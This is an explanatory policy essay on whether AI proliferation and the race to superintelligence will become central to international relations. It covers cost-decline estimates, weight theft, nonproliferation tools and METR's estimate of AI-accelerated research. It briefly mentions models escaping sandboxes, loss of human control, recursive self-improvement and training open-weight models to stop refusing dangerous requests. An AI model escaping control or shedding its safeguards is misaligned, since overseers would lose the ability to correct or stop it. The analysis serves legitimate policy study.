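# Will the spread of AI and the prospect of superintelligence become a central issue in international relations?

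## What the forecast says and how it could be tested

According to one forecast, the spread of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) and the fear of machines that surpass humans will, within a few years, be among the main things that states negotiate about, spend on and quarrel over. AI became a regular subject of diplomacy in the 2020s. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed the public what text-writing AI models could do. A year later the British government held the first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI, at Bletchley Park. Governments have since argued over who may buy the chips used to train such models, who should write the rules for them, and whether anyone should build machines more capable than people.

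The forecast is about what governments do. It could come true even if no machine ever surpasses human beings, provided that enough governments fear one, and it could fail if such machines arrive but governments hardly react. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky makes the first point in *We're all going to die?* (2026), which argues that the politics of existential risk from AI already shapes world politics, whether or not the feared machines appear. His evidence includes two warnings from China in September 2026. The minister of state security wrote that American AI seriously endangers Chinese infrastructure, and the internet regulator warned of advanced models escaping their sandboxes, the closed-off computer environments in which developers test them. Both warnings would count as "concern about AI", but the first is about a rival's technology and the second is about machines escaping anyone's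 control. They support quite different predictions, so the forecast needs to be split before anyone can test it.

### Three claims

The weakest claim is that AI in general becomes central to international relations. States would compete over AI because it makes them richer and better armed, as they have competed over oil and shipping, even if nobody feared the machines themselves. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this in *AI and International Security*. Drawing on interviews with senior national security leaders, they expect AI to reshape the balance of power by three routes: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources that support national power, and states' ability to understand and adapt to events around them. OpenAI, which published the paper, sells AI and so has reason to think it important, but the view is common well outside the industry. The Atlantic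 Council's *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* opens with the race to build data centres and the demand for chips that took the chipmaker Nvidia's value past five trillion dollars. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign policy experts how AI would affect the global order by 2035, taking for granted that it would.

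A stronger claim is that AI proliferation, the spread of powerful AI capabilities to more states, firms, groups and individuals, will become central. Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model performs well. The finished model is essentially a very large file of those numbers. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time, often keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, so it can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file, run it on their own machines and modify it, including by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

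Capability can therefore spread when a developer releases weights, a thief steals them, a competitor trains a new model on an existing one's answers, or the cost of training and running models falls. Customers can also use powerful models without having the weights. Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, points out that for several hundred dollars users can have frontier models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and outperform all but the best human programmers. He counts misuse by non-state actors, meaning groups and individuals outside any government, among the most pressing problems that advanced AI poses.

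Diplomats have a term for this worry, AI proliferation, but not yet much of a doctrine for dealing with it. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution that mentions AI proliferation to non-state actors. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, a project outline from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the risks as underexplored and says that debate tends to reduce them to autonomous weapons reaching armed groups. The project, which began in 2025, aims to map how non-state actors could gain access to AI, develop it themselves or repurpose it.

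The strongest claim is that loss of control, or a singularity, will become central to international relations. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The concern is superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described it to The Washington Times (2025) as AI "smarter than all people at basically all things".

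The idea that such a machine could come suddenly goes back to a 1965 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual tasks would also beat them at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process, in which AI does the research that builds better AI, is now called recursive self-improvement.

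Simple arithmetic shows why Good's argument is strong and where it could fail. Suppose the first generation of self-designed AI takes twelve months to produce the next, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The intervals are then 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum never exceeds 24 months, so in theory endless generations fit into two years. In general, if each interval is *r* times the last, the sum is 12/(1 − *r*) months when *r* is below 1. When *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues at a steady or slowing pace. The argument therefore depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. The need for chips, electricity and slow experiments raises *r*, and in practice some physical limit would stop the series long before it was complete.

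The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the prospect its best-known name in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Sheposh (2024) explains in *Technological singularity* that the word comes from astrophysics, where it means the region at the centre of a black hole in which gravity becomes infinite. Vinge applied it by analogy to a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that humans can no longer predict or steer events. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later put the singularity in 2045 and looked forward to it.

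Many experts doubt that the singularity will ever happen. The more serious of the objections that Sheposh reports is that computer hardware will run into physical limits, which is an argument for a high *r*. Another is that machines cannot surpass human intelligence because they lack the millions of years of evolution behind it, but this seems weak. IBM's Deep Blue, which had no evolutionary history, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a machine can outperform a brain without resembling one. More recent writers do not rely on growth becoming infinite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, considers AI that could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. That would be alarming even without a mathematical singularity, because governments would have to make a series of quick decisions, for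 example about new weapons of mass destruction, that they could not easily reverse.

Governments could take a singularity seriously for two conflicting reasons. They may fear that the machine will escape everyone's control, which is a reason to slow down, or that a rival will get it first, which is a reason to speed up. The rival would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a term popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others lastingly.

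If either of the stronger claims is true, AI in general is central as well. But the two stronger claims need not both be true, since a single company with a single data centre could cause a loss of control without any proliferation. The remedies can also conflict. A government that mainly fears the spread of AI will want fewer actors to control the most powerful models, but that concentration would worry someone who mainly fears a decisive strategic advantage.

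### Four tests for a central issue

Any issue can look central to the people who work on it, so for this forecast an issue counts as central to international relations if it passes four tests.

- Attention. Leaders raise the issue unprompted. A speech at an AI summit proves little, because the host chose the subject. A president who spends part of a general address on it has given up time for something else, which is why the number of leaders who bring up AI in their yearly speeches at the United Nations is worth counting.
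- Priority. States trade other interests for it. They accept lost exports, an angry ally or a concession in an unrelated dispute. This is the hardest test to pass and the hardest to fake.
- Action. States commit money, impose controls or take on obligations. Export controls, which are state limits on selling or renting advanced chips and related technology abroad, belong here. So does the incident channel, the direct line that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 for warning each other of serious AI incidents.
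- Persistence. The issue survives a change of leaders or a crisis elsewhere. Before the year 2000 governments spent heavily to keep computers from misreading the new date, and within months they had no reason to mention it again.

Nuclear weapons pass all four tests. Dwight Eisenhower made them the subject of his 1953 address to the UN General Assembly. In the 1960s the United States dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, meant largely to satisfy West Germany, which cleared the way for a treaty with the Soviet Union against the spread of the bomb. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The nuclear powers still spend tens of billions of dollars a year on their arsenals. The issue remained important after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

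AI can be a central issue without matching that record or ranking first, but it has to be comparable in importance to trade, territorial wars and nuclear arms on the agendas of the United States, China and a good number of other states. The same policy can bear on more than one claim, and motives are easy to misread. An American ban on selling chips to China slows the spread of capability, but the motive may only be rivalry. A state concerned with nonproliferation itself tends to put pressure on its friends, as the United States did in the 1970s when it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both under its protection, to give up their nuclear weapons programmes.

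| Claim | What would count for it | What looks similar but does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | A state gives ground on trade or territory to secure chips or access to models | A national AI strategy without a budget |
| AI proliferation | Limits on release or sale that bind allies as well as rivals; joint work against theft and misuse | Chip controls aimed at one competitor |
| Loss of control or a singularity | A state limits its own most advanced AI work if others do so too, or threatens a rival's project because of where self-improvement could lead | General spending on AI; speeches in praise of superintelligence |

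Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are no substitute for such evidence. Gunitsky collects several circulating in September 2026: 10% from a senior alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, 10–25% from its chief executive Dario Amodei, and 20% from Elon Musk. He objects that they treat uncertainty as risk. By risk he means that the probabilities are known, as in a lottery, but there are no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate them. The percentages reflect how confident particular people feel. They may influence governments, and if they do, the four tests should detect the effect.

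"The next few years" is best read as roughly 2027 to 2030, which fits the dates that people who expect rapid progress tend to give. Many leaders of the frontier companies believe that models will keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and would transform geopolitics, though he adds that it is "not a given". *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the Institute for Security Studies, cites a forecast that recursive self-improvement could come in 2027 if progress keeps accelerating as it has. Donald Trump's term as US president ends in January 2029, so the period also allows a test of whether the issue stays central under a new president. That test would remain open if the issue became central only in 2029 or 2030.

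### How scholars saw advanced AI before 2023

The academic study of international relations offers limited help with the stronger claims. Before 2023 it mostly treated AI as a tool that governments would use, which is a mild form of the first claim. The World Economic Forum's *How AI changes the way we need to think about international affairs* (2018) divides the uses into analytical, predictive and operational ones. Analytical systems might monitor the sensors that check whether a state is keeping to a treaty, and the paper describes their expected effect as "attenuated rather than transformative". Predictive systems, which might change what leaders expect from a given course of action, could matter more, but probably later. In the same year the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine and electricity, general technologies that shift the balance of power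 according to how well each state uses them.

Philosophers and computer scientists used to be the ones who studied superintelligence. Gunitsky names one political scientist, Nathan Sears, who took threats to the human species seriously, and says he has seen almost nobody else in the field ask how such a threat affects the structure of world politics. That is a little too sweeping. A year earlier, specialists in international relations, national security and AI had contributed to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, a lower bar than superintelligence. The contributors considered how competition over AGI, above all between the United States and China, might affect stability, and whether the ambiguous period before it arrives could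 be the most dangerous. Still, their work is about rivalry between states, a familiar subject in the field. There is little theory about what states do when they share a fear of the AI itself, and much of the argument relies on the single precedent of nuclear weapons.

### Why "Super Intelligence" is a poor thing to count

Searching American official documents for the word "superintelligence" is no longer a good way to measure fear of a singularity. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The rule covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents from then on, but leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI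 as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

The legal definition did not change either. "Super Intelligence" covers whatever already counted as AI in American law, which is any machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This includes email spam filters. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also notes that existing legal definitions stand for now. They may soon change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

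Word counts from before and after the order are hard to compare. As recently as June 2026, Trump signed an order that the *Federal Register* printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A jump in "Super Intelligence" after September therefore reflects an instruction about vocabulary, which the White House justified by praising the technology's promise and "limitless opportunities". Usage since then has been uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that announced its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then went back to "AI" further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near actual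 superintelligence, which would give it different meanings in Congress and the White House.

Reading statements for their content is slower but safer. In early December Trump said that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care, which is at most a faint sign of worry. Giella quotes a different kind of warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement. If heads of government began to say that to one another, in whatever words, it would be evidence for the third claim.

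## The argument that the spread of dangerous capability will force states to act

The argument depends only on AI that can help someone do mass harm becoming widely available, so it applies even without superintelligence. Such a capability first appears in a few very expensive models. Matching it then gets cheaper every year, and it spreads faster still when models are released, stolen or copied. More and more groups can then break into networks or make weapons. No government can protect its people alone, because the model used to do the damage may come from anywhere, so governments have to bargain with one another over who may have which capabilities.

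### From a few costly models to many hands

Two linked essays on the online forum LessWrong cover most of these steps. The first, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, is about weapons that are hard to make mainly because few people know how. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on biological weapons in the 1990s, but it grew its anthrax from a vaccine strain, which is harmless to people. Impurities weakened the sarin nerve gas it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Expert advice might have prevented both mistakes, and an AI model could give such advice to anyone able to run it. Nuclear weapons would spread less easily, because even a perfectly advised group would need uranium enrichment and heavy industry. The main worry is therefore biological, chemical and computer attacks. Companies will probably build the relevant skills into AI without meaning any harm, because drug discovery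 and security testing use the same knowledge.

*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) extends the point from terrorists to states. The ingredients of AI weapons, such as drone designs, 3D printers, chips and open-weight models, are already widespread and fairly easy to hide, so many second-rank powers can expect to build substantial forces of AI-guided drones. Ukraine, with about 40 million people, already makes 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day.

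The second LessWrong essay, *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, argues that better algorithms spread old capabilities and also give new ones to whoever owns the most hardware. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill takes 1,000 advanced chips, and that a better algorithm cuts this to 100. Groups with 100 chips can now train the model, while a company with 1,000 can train one ten times larger. The biggest developers should therefore usually come across a dangerous skill first. The essay calls the time before others can train models with that skill the "nonproliferation window".

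Dangerous models can also spread through theft, even before they become cheaper to train. In 2017 hackers published an attack on Microsoft Windows that they had stolen from the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying service. Microsoft had a month's warning to prepare a repair, but Russian hackers still used the stolen code that year in an attack on Ukraine that did more than $10 billion of damage. The agency could not get the code back. Model weights are also a file and can be stolen the same way. Each new developer that can afford to train a dangerous model gives thieves another target, and may itself decide to publish the weights.

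Distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, takes longer than theft but doesn't require a break-in. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computing used to train the original.

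A government that secures its own laboratories is still at risk from poor security at a start-up abroad. Threats are less effective against terrorist groups than they may be against a rival superpower, so advocates of nonproliferation want to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of these groups' hands. They borrow three tools from the control of weapons of mass destruction. States would track advanced chips, as they do fissile material, and stop smugglers from supplying rogue actors. They would protect the weights of the most advanced models like other state secrets. Developers would detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

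Chip tracking and secure weights achieve little unless most of the states that have chips and models take part, so states will have to bargain with each other. In its replies to readers, *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* calls cooperation between the United States and China likely. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons, although they were further apart in ideology and traded less with each other than the United States and China do. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, President George H. W. Bush kept up secret talks with Beijing, against the mood of the public and most of his party. The replies express the least confidence about how quickly states will act, because officials could fail to see what is happening until it is too late.

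### What four years do to a billion-dollar model

If the cost of training an AI system with a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a system that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years, or 1/81 (1/3⁴) of the original cost. Only governments and a few companies can afford to spend $1 billion, but a university or a wealthy cult could afford $12 million.

The threefold figure in *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* measures what a dollar buys, so it includes the effect of cheaper chips. The latest published comparison of estimates, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), gives a factor of 3.22 for better algorithms alone, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That number comes from research on the falling price of running open-weight models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes the method, which divides the effect of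 cheaper hardware out of the price trend.

Training and running models seem to have become more efficient at similar rates. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months, falling by a factor of about 2.7 each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all with halving times between six and eight months.

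Others think progress is much faster. The best guess in Epoch AI's article is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the high end of the estimates. MIRI is a Californian group that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

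| Fall per year | Basis | Cost after four years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54× | Low end in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | $178 million | 16 |
| 3× | Round figure | $12 million | 6.3 |
| 3.22× | Central estimate in the same paper | $9.3 million | 5.9 |
| 6.75× | High end in the same paper | $480,000 | 3.6 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | $100,000 | 3 |
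| 60× | MIRI | $77 | 1.7 |

The estimated cost after four years differs by a factor of about 370 between the two ends of a single confidence interval. Cheaper hardware lowers every cost estimate that counts only algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run gain in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. Including that gain raises the factor by which the cost falls each year from 3.22 to 4.8, and lowers the cost after four years from $9.3 million to $1.8 million.

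The row in which a billion-dollar model falls to $77 mostly reflects a rate measured over a short period and extended to four years, and is not a realistic forecast. The faster estimates may also include models that caught up partly through distillation or with data chosen to suit the tests. This only partly weakens the argument, because a group that wants a dangerous capability can also copy existing models, so the relevant cost is that of copying.

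A more serious doubt is whether small developers benefit as much from algorithmic progress as large ones do. Epoch AI reports an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also describes algorithmic progress so far as largely biased towards large scales. If so, average rates of progress overstate the gains that a group with a small cluster of chips can expect.

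Even so, modest capabilities now take much less computing to reproduce. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The computing needed for a low score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. At the frontier, however, the amount of computing accounted for 80–90% of performance. The newest capabilities therefore still require a lot of computing, and the frontier keeps moving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. But the proliferation argument does not depend on small groups catching up, because a model that can help make a pathogen remains dangerous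 after a better one appears.

The timing gives less support to a forecast about 2027 to 2030. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* estimates that by the early 2030s a leading company could afford to train an AI that matches human scientists in every field, and that the cost would fall to a few million dollars only towards the end of that decade. These dates may well be too late, since the calculation assumes that developers simply scale up text prediction, and an attacker could manage with a much less capable AI. Governments could also start bargaining as soon as a dangerous capability appears, years before it becomes cheap.

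### How governments could lose the choice

Some governments may prefer to wait for clearer evidence before restraining AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could prevent them from doing so later, even if they wanted to. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, has severe restraints in mind. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade, and check one another's compliance.

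His plan targets training because training is hard to hide. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch even small clusters. Deleting the model would not end the need for this monitoring, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and no state could prove to a rival that it had erased them all.

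Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, and sorts them by how easily governments could undo them. Four are reversible, among them the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as chips scattered beyond anyone's ability to trace them, or methods for spreading one training run over many small sites. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse:

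- continued algorithmic progress;
- new approaches that need far less training, or that make models more capable by running them longer;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of AI that can copy itself and keep going without human help.

Progress in algorithms can end states' chance to limit dangerous AI even if no one intends it to. If algorithms become 3.22 times more efficient each year, a limit on training compute that blocks a certain capability today would have to be about 100 times lower in four years to still block it. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, limits on computing would be useless. Meanwhile, smugglers and ordinary exporters carry chips to more countries, AI companies publish methods for distributed training, and the leading developers race to automate AI research, even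 though rules written for human researchers would do little to stop automated research.

There will be no clear signal when it becomes too late to act. Nobody knows how many untraced chips are too many, or knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore wants states to act before they are certain, by tracing chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, and requiring AI companies to report what their models can do. He also wants Washington and Beijing to exchange information about their data centres and AI capabilities.

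This gives governments a reason to negotiate before 2030, but they could also do nothing until little is left to negotiate. Encryption took roughly that course. For about thirty years the American government had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography because the machines were expensive. Academic researchers published strong methods in the late 1970s, ordinary computers became fast enough to run them by the early 1990s, and by about 2000 official attempts to stop the spread had failed. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* treats this as the best parallel to AI. It is good evidence that valuable software spreads as computing gets cheaper, but poor evidence that states will bargain over the spread, since the decisive fight was between the American government and its own researchers.

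### Could AI hide a nuclear weapons programme?

AI could also worsen the older problem of nuclear proliferation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) examines whether AI might help a state build nuclear weapons secretly. Inspectors and satellites have mainly looked for the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, which usually requires large, visible plants. AI could replace some of the scarce specialists on whom a secret programme depends. But it could also help inspectors search satellite images and trade records.

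Allison and Herzog expect the general-purpose tools that would help a secret programme to improve continuously, because commercial demand drives their development. They think detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis, as it did when inspectors discovered in 1991 how much they had missed in Iraq.

The model scores detection and concealment separately. Detection starts at 50 and gains 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. Concealment starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because materials and physics limit even a brilliantly advised programme. The gap between the scores determines the chance of detection, which never falls below 10%. States start secret attempts at an average rate of one every twenty years, equivalent to ten technically capable states each having a 0.5% chance of starting one in a given year. In a second version, the rate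 can rise up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead, because more states see an opportunity. Both versions estimate the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Concealment tools improve | Constant rate of attempts | Attempts rise with the chance of success | Attempts rise, but states invest heavily in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (doubling in 36 months) | 16% | 16% | Under 1% |
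| Faster (25 months) | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Very fast (7 months) | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The assumed rate of attempts explains much of this. At 0.05 attempts a year, the expected number over ten years is 0.5. If detectors caught only 10% of attempts, the minimum, the expected number of undetected attempts would be 0.45, and the chance of at least one would be 36%. The 33% in the table is therefore almost the highest value possible if the rate stays constant, however good AI becomes. Quadrupling the rate raises the limit to 83%, which is why the last row can reach 76%.

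Allison and Herzog say they are not predicting the future. The pattern in their results is more useful than the percentages. Better detection can nearly remove the risk if concealment improves slowly, but under very fast progress and a constant rate of attempts, it only cuts the risk from 33% to 32%. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that states would manage to use new technologies well in their nuclear programmes, and past forecasts of rapid nuclear spread have been wrong. A state whose attempt goes undetected would also still have to succeed in building a bomb.

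A secret nuclear programme built with AI's help would push nuclear weapons up the diplomatic agenda. It would push AI proliferation up the agenda only if states responded by restricting AI itself. Allison and Herzog recommend such restrictions for the fastest case, through export controls and limits on the release of model weights, while also giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

### Where the chain could break

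Defenders gain from AI too, and often sooner. The first developer to build a new capability can offer it to defenders before attackers have anything comparable, so a software company could repair flaws in its own code before attackers are able to exploit them. The years in the last column of the cost table then give defenders a head start. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) explains that society's defences depend on the time between developers telling governments about a dangerous capability and that capability spreading to malicious or irresponsible actors. A theft could eliminate that time. Governments also have to use the time, since a warning alone may not prevent an attack. The 2017 Windows attack succeeded even though Microsoft had been forewarned.

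The weapon probably determines whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A software company can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, which favours defenders wherever people install it promptly. With a pathogen, the attacker may need only one release, while the defender has to make a vaccine or drug and get it to each person. AI can shorten vaccine design more than it can shorten trials and manufacturing.

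Ferguson thinks the era of cheap drones favouring small countries is already passing, because the winning side will be the one with huge fleets, data centres and the AI to coordinate them. This conflicts with the fear that AI empowers the weak, but unlike a drone fleet, a virus can be made without factories. The proliferation argument is therefore strongest in biology and weakest where an attacker needs industrial scale.

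One reader of *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* objected that whoever controlled general-purpose AI might use it to greatly improve security and sabotage dangerous projects abroad. The author agreed that this was possible but said it would take enormous government intervention. Dangerous capability would still spread if governments did little.

Sceptics can also point out that model weights are useless without chips. The need for chips limits the scale of an attack more than it prevents attacks altogether. A few chips can run one copy of a model that gives expert advice, but a campaign with thousands of AI agents would need a data centre. Barnett notes that models that become dangerous only when they work on a problem for a very long time might also need large clusters, which governments could already be monitoring. Control over chips could therefore restrict the worst uses to a few actors even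 after the weights had spread.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from shared danger to diplomacy. A frightened government could instead police its own citizens, harden its networks or build up its forces. Some responses may even make the problem worse. Barnett warns, for example, that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Each state would also prefer to leave restraint to the others, and a country whose companies gain customers by giving away open-weight models has a reason to let the spread continue.

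Ferguson accepts that AI weaponry is spreading but still expects arms control to fail. States can hide or falsify software and training data, so he considers reliable verification nearly impossible. Inspectors inside a rival's AI laboratory would also have excellent opportunities to spy. He also thinks neither the United States nor China will accept limits in the race for more general AI. Ferguson invests in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, which stand to lose from strict limits, but his point about verification does not depend on his motives.

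The best reply is that states could verify an agreement limited to chips and large training runs with far less access to secrets than Ferguson assumes. Very large data centres are hard to hide, unlike copies of a model, and a handful of factories make practically all the most advanced AI chips. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Barnett concedes that leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today, but thinks they might if they came to see it as the way to avoid catastrophe.

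Even Ferguson thinks that Washington and Beijing may cooperate to keep AI from helping terrorists or accidentally starting a war. Such cooperation would count as action on AI proliferation, but it would show that the issue was a priority only if they sacrificed other interests for it, for example if China stopped its companies from releasing a popular model, or if the United States gave up chip sales to a friendly government that refused to trace the chips.

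## The argument that a race to superintelligence will dominate world politics

Cheap and widely available AI would trouble governments even if machines never surpassed people. Another argument for the forecast depends on governments expecting that machines will, and soon. It has four steps:

1. AI takes over much of the work of AI research, which speeds up progress.
2. The developer that automates research first pulls further ahead of the rest.
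3. The lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage for the state that controls it.
4. Rival states see this coming, so they have to race, sabotage the leader or negotiate.

States act on what they expect, so rivals could race, sabotage each other or negotiate even if no lead ever became decisive. If they did any of these on a large enough scale, the prospect of a singularity would become central to international relations.

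The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead of China. He expected automated research to compress about a decade of progress into a year or less. He argued for speed partly on safety grounds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country two years ahead could spend some of that time making its AI safe, whereas a country two months ahead might not dare to. Washington could then use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, so he cared greatly about who built it first.

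### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

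METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

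The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI handles better than open-ended research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that its methods give it a lead worth protecting.

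OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures the share of research tasks that the company's AI agents finish without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share averages 46% but varies widely by type of task, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

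Uneven performance matters because the slowest part of the work can slow down the whole. If agents did 46% of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.85 times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa likewise argues that faster coding can raise output only up to a ceiling when other work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on that other work, even instant coding can at most double their output.

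The bottleneck may shrink as agents learn to do the other work, and METR found nothing obvious that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, though he calls the extrapolation naive. METR's staff had not expected such a large speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

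A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement to arrive sooner than the last. A single year of faster progress can't show that progress will keep accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

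### From a lead to a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain how automating research could widen a lead. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI work around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to a factor of ten, a decade of progress would take a year.

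Suppose two states are six months apart when the leader reaches this tenfold pace. By the time the follower reaches it six months later, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. The follower is still six months behind in time, but the technological gap has grown tenfold. At the twofold pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, six months would bring only one year's worth of such progress, which would hardly let anyone overpower a nuclear state.

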